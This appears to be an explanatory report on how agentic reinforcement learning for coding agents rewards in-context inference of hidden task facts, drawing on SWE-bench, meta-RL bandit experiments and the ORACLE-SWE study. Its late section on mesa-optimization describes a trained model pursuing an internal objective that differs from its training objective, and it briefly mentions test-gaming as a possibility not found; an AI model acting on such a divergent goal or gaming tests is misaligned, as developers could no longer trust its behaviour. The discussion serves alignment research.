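# Hidden per-instance variation in agentic reinforcement-learning tasks

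## What can a task hide from an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and adjusting the system to make behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers now use it on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. In most early uses, the model wrote a single answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, and was scored on it. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model works through a task in many steps, issuing a command, reading the result, and using it to choose the next command. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, uses this difference to distinguish the field from earlier language-model training, and treats the model as an agent making a sequence of decisions.

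Training can make a model do well on such tasks by storing the right behaviour in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, or by making it good at working out, during the task, what that particular task requires. The second ability helps only if the task leaves the agent something to discover.

### The training loop

Training tasks come from a task mixture, a collection of tasks with a frequency for each. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final submission. During an episode the model takes turns with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, executes its commands and returns their output. Each returned text is an observation. The model's policy π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action given the history so far, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where o stands for observations and a for actions. The model's weights determine the policy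 and do not change during an episode.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a complete version of the loop, which they used to train an open model with 72 billion weights to repair software. One round goes like this:

1. The trainers draw a batch of problems, 300 at first, from a pool of 7,249.
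2. The model attempts each problem ten times, in ten separate episodes. Every episode opens with a prompt that describes the tools and gives the text of a bug report. It ends when the model issues a "submit" command or runs into a limit, at first 40 turns.
3. A test program gives the episode 1 if the final code passes and 0 if it fails. Long episodes lose points: with the 40-turn limit, every step past the tenth costs a thirtieth of a point.
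4. The trainers compare each score with the average of its group of ten. They then adjust the weights so that text from above-average episodes becomes more likely and text from below-average episodes less likely.

The comparison uses the formula advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation. Suppose three of the ten attempts succeed and none is long enough to lose points. The average is then 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. If all ten had succeeded or all ten had failed, every advantage would be zero and the trainers would drop the group.

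Every step in an episode receives the same training signal, so a look-up that exposed the cause of the bug is reinforced as much as a pointless look-up in the same successful attempt. Golubev and colleagues list this as a basic weakness of the method. Useful look-ups are reinforced more overall only because they appear more often in attempts that succeed. The length penalty also discourages look-ups, since each one makes the attempt longer.

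Other trainers use much the same reward, including *SWE-Master* (2026), which has a pass-or-fail score. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) say test-based feedback made possible the recent training of models such as Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5, but they find it too coarse and add a score from a second model. The setup also appears outside software repair. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) assumes a single reward at the end of the episode for both tool-calling and coding tasks.

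### One software task from start to finish

The usual format for software tasks goes back to *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) with a snapshot of all the project's files from before a programmer resolved the issue. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change, and removed every task where no test went from failing to passing.

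These fail-to-pass tests check whether a new fix solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which succeed both before and after the original fix, check that the new fix does not break the rest of the code. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. An issue counts as resolved only if all the tests in both sets pass, and an agent's resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 tasks screened by professional programmers, explains that the agent gets the issue text and the code but never sees the tests. For this reason, they are called hidden tests.

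The benchmark no longer measures the strongest models well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because many of the remaining failures traced back to faulty tests, and because every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. The benchmark's format is still in use, though. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors in other programming languages, with images, and with longer tasks. The pool that Golubev and colleagues trained on also follows this format.

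One task, printed in full in the paper, comes from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry that can store a dataset in pieces called shards. A user builds a ten-row dataset, replaces its contents with a nine-row copy using `set_shard`, and finds that `get_shape` still reports ten rows. The task is real, but the steps below are a plausible example of how an agent might work on it, not a recorded run.

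| What the agent does | What it knows afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reads the prompt | The symptom, a script that triggers it, and the right answer (nine rows). The cause is open, and so is the file that needs changing. |
| Runs the user's script | The fault occurs in this copy of the code: the script prints ten rows. |
| Searches for `get_shape` and opens the file | Where the function gets its row count, and what `set_shard` fails to update. |
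| Edits the code that writes a shard | What the file now contains. Whether the edit works is open. |
| Runs the script again | The reported case now gives nine rows. |
| Submits | Nothing further. The hidden test runs after the episode has ended, and the result goes to the trainers. |

The hidden test for this task is nearly a copy of the user's script, so the agent's second run of the script comes close to showing whether its fix will pass. The list of pass-to-pass tests is empty for this task, so an edit that broke some other feature would still earn full reward. For any issue that reports an error, the system prompt recommends reproducing the error first and rerunning the script after the fix, so an agent that does both may be following that advice without having weighed what it needs to know.

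### Stated, readable, or found by acting

A task is partially observable when the agent sees only part of the state that determines what its actions will do. In software repair, for example, Golubev and colleagues define the state as the complete software environment, including all its files and running processes, while the agent sees only the output of its own commands. The gap is large, since Jimenez and colleagues report that the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines.

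Most of what the agent can't see doesn't affect the task. In this report, a hidden variable is a fact about the task instance that affects which actions succeed but can't be determined from the prompt.

The prompt states some facts, so they are not hidden. In one prompt, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls `kernS` on that same input. The agent still has to find the faulty line, but it doesn't have to guess what a successful fix must achieve.

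Other facts are readable, meaning the agent can settle them by opening a file or a page, but it may still fail to use them. In one SWE-bench task, the documentation generator Sphinx formats a certain heading wrongly when a configuration setting is on. The setting can also be off, and the neighbouring function in the same file checks it before doing anything. The model that Jimenez and colleagues tested had the whole file in its input. It edited the right function but wrote it as though the setting were always on, so its change failed a hidden test with the setting off.

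The agent can discover the last kind only by acting and seeing the result. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from TextWorld, a family of text adventure games. The agent has no map, but when it types "go south", it learns that it is standing in front of a garden. In a software task, the agent may have to run the existing tests to learn whether they work on the machine it is using.

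There is no sharp line between facts an agent can read and facts it must find by acting. Golubev and colleagues include a demonstration in which a script meant to print the first ten prime numbers includes 4, 6, 8 and 9 in its output. The agent notices that a loop stops one step too early only after it runs the script and sees the wrong numbers. A careful reader of the code could have predicted that output without running anything, so how much an agent must find out by acting depends partly on how well it can predict what code will do. In WebShop, a simulated online store that *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses as an example, each click is an action and the next page is its result. Clicking through to a product description is still closer to reading, since the text existed before the click.

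Some hidden facts also cannot be learned from any observation. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user points out that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. The agent would need luck or a memory of the real fix. Training on a task like this cannot teach inference, because nothing in the episode points to the answer. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks from their pool if the agent would have had to guess function names or other identifiers.

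### Memorizing and identifying

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, is the study of how a system can learn to adapt. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a robot cook. No two kitchens have the same layout, and the pots may be in any cabinet. A robot that trains in many kitchens can learn how to get to know a new one quickly, instead of learning only the layout of a single kitchen. In meta-RL, a slow outer loop changes the weights over many tasks, and a fast inner loop adapts to the task at hand. In RL², a well-known method, the inner loop is just a network that chooses its next action from the history of its own actions and their results. A language model that works with a growing transcript of commands and outputs has the same form.

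A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, is a simple example of the contrast (the numbers are made up). One arm pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Before each episode, a coin flip decides which arm is better, and the player isn't told the result. Each episode lasts ten pulls.

A player that always pulls the left arm wins 5 times per episode on average. This is a memorized policy, meaning that the task-specific content of the behaviour is stored in the weights and does not depend on feedback during the task. A player that tries the left arm once, stays with it after a win, and switches for good after a loss averages about 6.6 wins. Its first pull wins half the time and identifies the better arm with 80% reliability, so each of the nine later pulls wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A player that kept revising its guess would do somewhat better. This is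 in-context identification, in which the player infers the hidden variable from observations within the episode and acts on it, with no change to its weights.

If the left arm were better in every episode, "always left" would win eight times out of ten and no policy could beat it. Training would then not favor a player that pays attention to results. In theory, there is a precise answer to how much the better arm must vary between episodes before using results beats always pulling the same arm. The practical test for a trained player is to swap the arms and see whether its pulls follow the better one.

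Identification is harder in software tasks than in the bandit. In the standard meta-RL setup that Beck and colleagues describe, the agent sees its reward after every action, whereas a coding agent gets its only reward after the episode ends and until then has to rely on error messages and test output. The training loop makes ten attempts at each problem, but each attempt starts with an empty history and can pass information to the others only through the weights. The agent does start with a description of the task, though a GitHub issue is only a partial one. If the description were complete, the problem would be what Beck and colleagues call multi-task reinforcement learning, which is easier because nothing is left to identify.

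Coding agents can also combine what they remember from training with evidence from the task. In one SWE-bench task from the web framework Django, hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while solving this task, recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1 and reasoned that its copy of the code might be slightly older. The model remembered the parameter's name from training, but its judgement that the parameter was still missing depended on which version of the code it had been given.

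The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Developers can learn a good deal about a memorized policy by running it on tasks like those it trained on. An agent that identifies hidden variables has learned a rule for turning evidence into behaviour, so new evidence after release can lead it to do things it never did in training, even though its weights have not changed. Users often want this, for instance when the agent has to repair a repository it did not train on. But the agent's good behaviour in training shows only how it acts on the conclusions it reached there, and Beck and colleagues caution that policies of the RL² type may generalize poorly beyond their training tasks. In unfamiliar settings, a memorized policy can also go wrong, usually by giving a stock response that does not fit, whereas an agent that identifies hidden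 variables can draw the wrong conclusion about its situation and then act on it competently.

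## When does training reward inference during the task over a memorized policy?

In the two-armed bandit, watching the results helped the player only because the better arm changed between episodes. In any task, the most extra reward an agent can earn in training through inference is the best score it could get by using feedback minus the best score it could get from the prompt alone.

### The gap between two policies

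Write x for the prompt, z for the hidden variable, and h for everything the agent has done and seen since it read the prompt. The training mixture determines how often each value of z goes with a given prompt. That frequency, p(z | x), is the right belief for an agent that has not yet acted. Once the agent takes an action a and sees an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

p(z | x, h, a, o) ∝ p(o | z, x, h, a) × p(z | x, h)

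The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand sides still need rescaling to sum to one. Each candidate value of z gains weight to the extent that it made what the agent saw likely. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the agent's own action is not evidence about z, because the agent chose it without knowing z. Editing a file does not make the bug more likely to be in that file, though the test result after the edit might.

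Now compare two policies on the same prompt:

- V_feedback(x) is the highest expected return of any policy that may base each action on both x and h.
- V_prompt(x) is the highest expected return of any policy that sees x alone, and so commits to all its actions in advance.
- G(x) = V_feedback(x) − V_prompt(x) is the gap between them.

The gap is never negative, since a policy with access to feedback can always ignore it. A memorized policy can earn at most V_prompt, so the average of G over the prompts in the mixture is the largest advantage that inference can have in training. (Chance events during an episode, such as a download that times out, can also make feedback useful. The argument here leaves them aside.)

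In software tasks, V_prompt is a weak baseline, because a policy that sees only the prompt has to write its patch without opening a file. A large gap doesn't show that the task requires difficult inference, because reading one file may close most of it.

The source of the gap is easiest to see when the agent makes one observation, at cost c, and then takes one final action a that earns r(a, z). The value of that information is

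Σₒ p(o | x) · maxₐ E[r(a, z) | x, o] − maxₐ E[r(a, z) | x] − c

In the first term, the agent picks its action after seeing o, and in the second, it picks beforehand. Beliefs after an observation average out to the belief before it, so any fixed action has the same expected reward in both terms. The gain therefore comes entirely from observations that make the agent switch actions, and an observation that never changes the choice adds no expected reward, however much the agent learns from it.

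### What has to hold for the gap to be positive

Training rewards inference during the task only if the prompt x leaves z uncertain. If p(z | x) is 1 for some value of z, every other value starts with probability zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the agent observes. Observations then can't change the agent's belief about z, so it can do just as well by acting on the prompt alone.

The best action also has to depend on z. Suppose a crash has two possible causes and the same one-line fix repairs both. That fix is the best action whatever the agent believes about the cause, so identifying the cause doesn't raise its score.

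Training rewards inference during the task only if feedback carries information about z. If every value of z predicts the same observations, seeing them doesn't change the agent's belief about z. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, on a series of different bandits, and gave it its last action and last reward as inputs. When they removed only the reward input, which left the network with no information about z, performance fell to chance on every bandit task.

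Enough of the episode has to remain for the agent to use what it learns. Another of Wang and colleagues' bandits shows this well. It has eleven arms and episodes of five pulls. One of ten ordinary arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, and the position of the good arm changes at random between episodes. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount encodes which arm is the good one. On the first pull, the eleventh arm earns 0.55 on average and an ordinary arm earns 1.4, so looking up the answer costs 0.85. From the payouts one can work out the totals:

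- Committing to one ordinary arm for all five pulls earns 7 on average.
- Trying ordinary arms in turn until the 5 appears, and then staying there, earns 11.
- Pulling the eleventh arm once and then the good arm four times earns 20.55.

The trained network learned the last of these. The look-up would have lowered total reward in an episode with a single pull, but two pulls would have been enough for it to raise the total.

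Finally, the weights must be unable to store the answer for each training prompt, which is the requirement that z be uncertain, applied to the training data. Ortega and colleagues note that an agent has to train on many mazes to learn how to explore a new one, and the same is true of the robot cook's kitchens. But having many tasks is not enough if each prompt identifies its z. A bug report may be compatible with two causes for someone who hasn't seen it before, but in a fixed training pool the same report always has the same cause, so p(z | x) over the pool is 0 or 1. For a policy with enough capacity, the gap on that prompt is zero in training even though it would be large on a new report. The pool that Golubev and colleagues trained on has this form because each problem has its own issue text.

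*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained an agent on 1,000 maze layouts without telling it which one it was in, so even an agent that had memorized all of them would still have had to look around to identify its maze. The paper then tested the agent on 1,000 new layouts.

Whether a model stores the answers depends on how often training repeats each prompt, and on whether thousands of separate answers are easier to learn than the habit of looking for the answer during the task. If both policies score equally well on the training pool, comparing their expected returns can't predict which one the model will learn.

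### A worked example

A bug has two possible causes, A and B. Each needs a different fix, and the agent can submit only once. Given the prompt, the cause is A with probability p ≥ 0.5. The agent can run a check that correctly identifies the cause with probability q ≥ 0.5, whichever the cause is.

Without the check, the agent should submit the fix for A, and it succeeds with probability p. With the check, a report of "A" only confirms the plan. A report of "B" raises the probability of B to

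(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

which is above one half exactly when q is greater than p. In that case the agent should follow the check, and it succeeds with probability pq + (1 − p)q = q. If q is no greater than p, the agent should submit the fix for A whatever the check reports, and it still succeeds with probability p. Before cost, then, the check adds max(0, q − p).

| Prior for A (p) | Accuracy of check (q) | Probability of B after a report of "B" | Success without check | Success with check | Gain before cost |
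|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The check in the third row is as accurate as in the first, and a report of "B" should still lower the agent's confidence considerably, but not enough to change the submission. This matters for language models because p depends on what the model already knows. A model that knows the repository well may start at 0.95 while a weaker one starts at 0.60, and the same task then rewards the weaker model for checking and the stronger one for submitting without checking.

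A check must bring a larger benefit to be worth running when extra steps are penalized. Under Golubev and colleagues' length penalty, a check that adds two steps past the tenth lowers the reward by about 0.07. The check is still clearly worth running in the first row, but barely worth it in the second and not worth it in the third.

### One look-up or many observations

An agent can identify some hidden variables with a single observation. In the eleven-armed bandit, the informative arm is in the same place every episode, so the network can store its first move in the weights, and only the second move depends on what it sees. Many software facts can be found the same way, such as a version number in a configuration file with a standard location. This is a very limited form of in-context identification, and an observer who watched the agent's first move would learn nothing about whether it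 could infer anything harder.

The agent can infer other variables only from several noisy observations, so it has to keep a tally, weigh conflicting reports, and decide when to stop. In the bug example with p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, a single check doesn't improve the success rate. Suppose the agent can instead run two checks whose errors are independent. If both report "B", the probability of B rises to 0.81, and the agent should switch. This happens rarely, but it raises the success rate from 0.95 to 0.981. An agent that judges each observation by its immediate benefit will therefore sometimes stop too early. The errors must be independent, because running the same deterministic test twice gives the same answer both times.

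Wang and colleagues also built a task of this harder kind, a "restless" bandit with two arms whose payout probabilities change slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network can tell which type of episode it is in only from a run of wins and losses, not from a single pull. The trained network lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, and less than a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. When the researchers fitted such rules to the network's choices, they found that it gave recent results more weight in the fast-changing episodes, as it should, so it had inferred how fast the odds were changing and adjusted how it learned.

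### What trained networks have learned

These bandits belong to a line of experiments that Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues began independently in 2016. In RL², Duan and colleagues group episodes into trials, each with its own task. The network's memory carries over between episodes within a trial and resets when a new trial begins. Training maximizes the reward for the whole trial. Duan and colleagues argue that as long as different tasks call for different strategies, the agent must act on its belief about which task it is in. Exploration needs no separate bonus under this objective. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the point, noting that an agent that scores points over several episodes gains from exploring early because it does better in the later ones.

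On small problems, the method was close to optimal. With five arms and ten pulls, the network earned an average reward of 6.7, compared with 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, which is provably optimal for a closely related problem. In small mazes, successful runs averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, because the agent usually retained the target's location. Occasionally it failed to and searched again.

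With fifty arms and 500 pulls, however, the network scored 439 and the Gittins index scored 464. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins player, and it matched its score. The network could therefore represent the better policy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. So when the gap is positive, inference earns more reward, but training may still fail to find it.

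Wang and colleagues found the same limit with a task adapted from a classic experiment on monkeys. In each episode, the agent sees two unfamiliar images, and the same one is rewarded in every trial. A successful agent guesses on the first trial and chooses correctly from then on. With their better network design, only 43% of training runs reached that level, although the runs were identical except for their random starting point.

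Ortega and colleagues explain why a network trained in this way should come to resemble a Bayesian reasoner. They start with prediction. In each training sequence, a program draws a hidden z, generates data from it, and scores the network's predictions without ever showing it z. The predictions with the lowest average loss are then

p(next | past) = Σ_z p(z | past) · p(next | z, past)

The prediction that minimizes the training loss is the average of what each hypothesis predicts, weighted by the current belief. A network that reaches this minimum behaves as though it were updating a belief, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. This is called amortized inference because training does most of the computation in advance.

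If a coin has an unknown bias and every bias is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). Three heads in a row therefore give 4/5. Only the counts matter, so "heads, tails" should leave the predictor in the same state as "tails, heads". Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states, which formed nearly the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

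The argument for decisions is similar but harder to carry out, because the optimal policy is not available to learn from and training has to improve the policy itself. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if training reaches its optimum, the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy even though the network's weights are frozen. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one that attains V_feedback.

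Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the claim on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough for them to calculate the optimal behaviour. They made three comparisons:

1. They gave trained networks and optimal agents the same tasks and found their behaviour almost indistinguishable.
2. They followed separate training runs over time. The runs differed early on and then converged on the optimal policy.
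3. They learned a mapping from the optimal agent's internal states, such as counts of wins and losses, to the network's memory states, and another mapping back. The mapped states produced similar outputs, which suggests that the network keeps an equivalent tally.

The match in outputs is better evidence than the match in internal states, because memory states in untrained networks often mapped onto the optimal agent's states about as closely as those in trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this happens because a random recurrent network already retains a trace of its inputs. The trained network's learning also appears to differ in kind from the learning that changes weights. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compared the two on three families of tasks. Ordinary learners picked up the structure of a task piece by piece, while meta-trained networks picked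 up nearly all of it at once, as Bayesian inference would.

All this holds for tasks like those in training. Ortega and colleagues warn that their argument does not cover sequences longer than the training ones, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) found that performance degraded past that length in every model it tested. The learned inference is also specific to how the training tasks varied. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on bandits in which the two arms' winning probabilities always sum to one, so that a pull of either arm gives information about both. Those networks used this link and beat networks trained on independent arms. They did worse when the arms were independent, because they drew conclusions that the evidence did not support.

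### Is this a learning algorithm inside a learning algorithm?

Wang, Botvinick and colleagues extended the idea to neuroscience in 2018. They proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex much as reinforcement learning trains these networks, and that the cortex then runs a faster learning process of its own. In their simulations, a network with frozen weights raised its learning rate when payoffs became volatile, as people do.

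Adam Scholl brought this work to AI alignment researchers' attention in 2020 by summarizing an interview with Botvinick. According to Scholl, a second learning algorithm emerges whenever reinforcement learning trains the weights of a system with memory on a series of related tasks. The DeepMind researchers had not set out to build such an algorithm. Scholl found this alarming and took it as tentative evidence of a strong tendency towards mesa-optimization.

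That term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer in this sense. The worry is that it may competently pursue an internal objective that differs from the one used to train it.

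Rohin Shah replied that the result was basic reinforcement-learning theory. He argued that the best policy in a bandit has to depend on past rewards, and that training should be expected to find something close to the best policy, so seeing it do so shouldn't change anyone's mind. He accepted the description "learning a learning algorithm" but thought "conditioning on observations" was just as accurate. He also thought the experiments gave almost no evidence about whether the weights encode a search.

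The derivation above supports Shah on the main point. It uses only expected returns, and it predicts that a well-trained agent will respond to evidence whenever the gap is large enough. It also shows that Scholl's three conditions are not sufficient, because an agent with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on related tasks, has no need to infer anything if each prompt already identifies its task. Wang and colleagues' 2016 list of ingredients came closer to being sufficient, since it included the last action and reward as network inputs.

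Abram Demski asked why training would produce a learner inside the model when the training algorithm already adjusts the weights. He suggested two reasons. Rewards may be so sparse that an inner learner with its own, more frequent signal makes faster progress, or the training algorithm may learn too slowly, or adapt its speed too poorly, for the task. Hubinger added a simpler reason. The training algorithm can use the result of an action only after the agent has taken it, so any learning needed to choose the action must happen inside the model.

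Hubinger's reason applies most directly to coding agents, since their weights stay fixed during an episode and evidence can affect later actions only through the history. Another participant in the discussion objected that some algorithms can update the weights after every step. He would expect a learned learner to appear even then, because small weight changes are a clumsy way to keep a running tally and a network's memory can do it directly. His argument seems right, and it makes Demski's second reason more plausible. Demski's first reason is more speculative for coding agents because it needs a signal during the task that correlates with the final reward, and how well test results provide one is an empirical question.

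Demski also distinguished learning a task from locating it. He imagined a system that predicts the weather. If rainy days always come in pairs, it can store that fact. If the pattern keeps changing, it has to work out the current pattern from recent days, and at some level of variety a general method of adapting may be easier to learn than every pattern separately. When a language model is shown a few sums and continues them correctly, the examples may only have helped it recognize that the task is arithmetic, which it could already do. In the notation used here, the model's belief about z changes whether it locates a task or learns one, but when it locates a task, the right response to each value of z is already in its weights, while learning requires it to construct the response as well. Demski thought the boundary was fuzzy but meaningful, and Shah saw a continuous spectrum.

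Much of the disagreement is about what "learning" and "mesa-optimization" mean. The trained bandit players learn in the sense that their behaviour changes with evidence, and neither side denied this. If any such learning counts as mesa-optimization, every capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will be a mesa-optimizer, whatever any experiment shows. Under Hubinger and colleagues' narrower definition, the experiments don't settle whether the players are mesa-optimizers, because an optimal bandit player could be little more than a table that maps counts of wins and losses to arms.

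Two agents can behave identically in training, one by searching for good actions and the other by applying stored rules to a running tally of its observations, and then behave very differently in situations that training did not cover. Telling them apart requires testing them outside the training mixture or examining their internal computation. Mikulik and colleagues examined the internal computation and found the tally, which is compatible with search but does not require it.

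Scholl's best evidence for search was a two-step task in Wang and colleagues' 2016 experiments. The agent's first choice leads to one of two places, usually the expected one but a quarter of the time the other. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which is which changes between episodes. When the agent reaches a place by the unlikely route and gets a reward there, an agent that simply repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again, while one that plans ahead will switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the reward. The trained network switched, but Wang and colleagues noted that an agent that doesn't plan can behave the same way if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network did this.

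## What is hidden in a coding task, and how much does it matter?

In the bandit experiments, the researchers chose the hidden variable and made sure that some action would reveal it. In a software task, the hidden variables come from a real bug report and codebase, and nobody plans them. One task usually has several, and the agent may have no way to find out some of them.

### What varies from task to task

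Five kinds of fact differ between SWE-bench-style tasks and are usually missing from the prompt.

| Fact | What reading reveals | What running code reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | Usually enough to find it | A shortcut, if the bug raises an error |
| How the program reaches the faulty code | The answer, if the agent follows the calls from file to file | The answer at once, if the error occurs inside the faulty code |
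| Which existing functions the fix should use | Usually the answer | What a function returns for a given input |
| How to run the project and its tests | Instructions, which may be incomplete | Whether a command works |
| What the hidden tests will accept | The behaviour in the issue and the project's conventions | Whether the patch does what the agent thinks the issue asks for |

The code to change may be in more than one place. In a task from Vuls, a security scanner written in Go, the original fix changes three stretches of one file and one stretch of another. The functions a fix needs may be close by. A fix in Sphinx calls `unparse`, a small helper defined inside the function that the fix changes, so an agent that opens the function will see it. How to run the tests also depends on the project. Django has its own test script, with an option that selects the database settings, and an agent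 that tries a standard test command instead may get errors unrelated to the bug.

Of the five, the hardest to find out is what the hidden tests will accept. One hidden test in Django creates a constraint with a parameter called `violation_error_code` and checks that the constraint stores its value under the same name. An agent that builds the feature correctly but picks another name fails the test, and running its own code won't reveal the problem because the code works.

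### Supplying the hidden facts one at a time

One way to find out how much a hidden fact matters is to tell the agent the answer and see how many more tasks it solves. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, did this for five "signals" that match the five facts above. They chose the signals by reviewing earlier coding agents and studies of why those agents fail, and extracted a perfect version of each from the benchmark's own data:

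- **Edit location.** The stretches of code that the original fix changed, with file paths, function names and line numbers.
- **Execution context.** The stack trace, meaning the chain of function calls in progress when the error occurred, from running the fail-to-pass tests on the buggy code. Each call comes with a window of 15 lines of surrounding code. The researchers masked the parts of the trace that came from the tests.
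- **API usage.** Every function call that the original fix added or changed, with its arguments, its approximate position and, unless the function is built into the language, its definition.
- **Reproduction test.** The source code of the fail-to-pass tests, their names and the command that runs them. The researchers also installed these tests in the repository, so the agent could run them after each edit.
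- **Regression test.** The command that runs the project's existing tests, with a list of those that must still pass.

Only 281 of the 1,243 tasks had a usable stack trace. In many Python tasks, the error arises when the test compares the program's answer with the right one, so the trace doesn't include the faulty code. For tasks without a usable trace, the researchers placed a recorder at the lines that the original fix changed to capture the calls that led there.

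The agent ran in SWE-agent, a simple scaffold with a command line and a file editor, and could take up to 120 steps. Li and colleagues presented each signal in the prompt as a coworker's finding and told the agent to trust it. The tasks came from three benchmarks: 459 from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent issues, and 431 from SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in Python and Go. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on Verified, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other two.

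About two-thirds of the tasks were bug fixes, a quarter were new features, and the rest reorganized existing code (refactoring). Success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Signal supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.3 | 28.4 |
| Regression test | 29.2 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| Edit location | 37.1 | 21.6 | 39.0 |
| API usage | 37.7 | 21.2 | 50.0 |
| Execution context | 39.8 | 22.6 | 40.9 |
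| Reproduction test | 67.3 | 59.5 | 70.4 |

The reproduction test contributes the most by a wide margin in every column, and the regression test contributes the least. The order of the other three varies. On SWE-bench-Live and Pro, execution context and API usage contribute about equally and edit location contributes less, while on Verified, edit location contributes more than API usage. The reproduction test helps most with new features, where success rises more than fourfold. A feature request can leave names and details open, whereas a bug report at least describes the wrong behaviour.

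The middle of the ranking is also hard to interpret because the signals overlap. The API signal includes the file to edit, an approximate line number, and the arguments of each call, which are pieces of the original fix. The recorded stack traces lead to the lines that need changing. An agent with either signal therefore knows roughly where to work, which may partly explain why the edit location alone ranks lower on two of the benchmarks.

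A small gain doesn't prove that a fact is unimportant, since the agent may usually find it without help. The experiment measures how much the agent is held back by what it still doesn't know. This may explain why API usage adds less on Verified. Li and colleagues inspected 50 tasks there and found that most calls were to basic built-in functions and most of the rest were to popular libraries, which models probably know from training. Across the benchmarks, however, about 82% of calls to functions that weren't built in were to the repository's own functions, which an agent can look up.

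### Why the reproduction test is worth so much

The agents' average action counts per task help explain the result. Without any signal, an agent read 8.0 files, made 8.8 edits and ran 11.5 test commands. With the edit location, it read only 4.0 files but made slightly more edits, 9.3. With the reproduction test, it read 4.4 files, made 6.2 edits and ran 4.7 test commands. Knowing where to work reduced the agent's searching but not the number of changes it tried, whereas knowing what the code had to do reduced both.

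Pairs of signals show the same dependence. Li and colleagues tried all ten pairs with GPT-4o on Verified and with GPT-5 on the Python part of Pro. With pairs that included the reproduction test, the models solved 59% to 68% of the Verified tasks and 57% to 80% of the Pro tasks. With the other pairs, they solved at most 44% on Verified and 48% on Pro. GPT-5 solved 80% of the Pro tasks when given the edit location and the reproduction test, but only 48% when given the edit location and API usage, so the location helps an agent much more when it also knows the requirement.

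Agents given all five signals succeeded at least 97% of the time in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark tested. The researchers take this as support for their list being complete, and it does suggest that the agents needed little else to produce a passing patch. But the agents already had the places to edit, the calls to make with their exact arguments, and the tests to pass, so the remaining work was often close to filling in a template.

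Li and colleagues found no evidence that agents with the tests cheated by writing code that passed them without solving the problem. They read 50 of the patches and had a version of GPT-5 label the others. Their explanation is that the issue text is often ambiguous, while the tests show precisely when the code fails.

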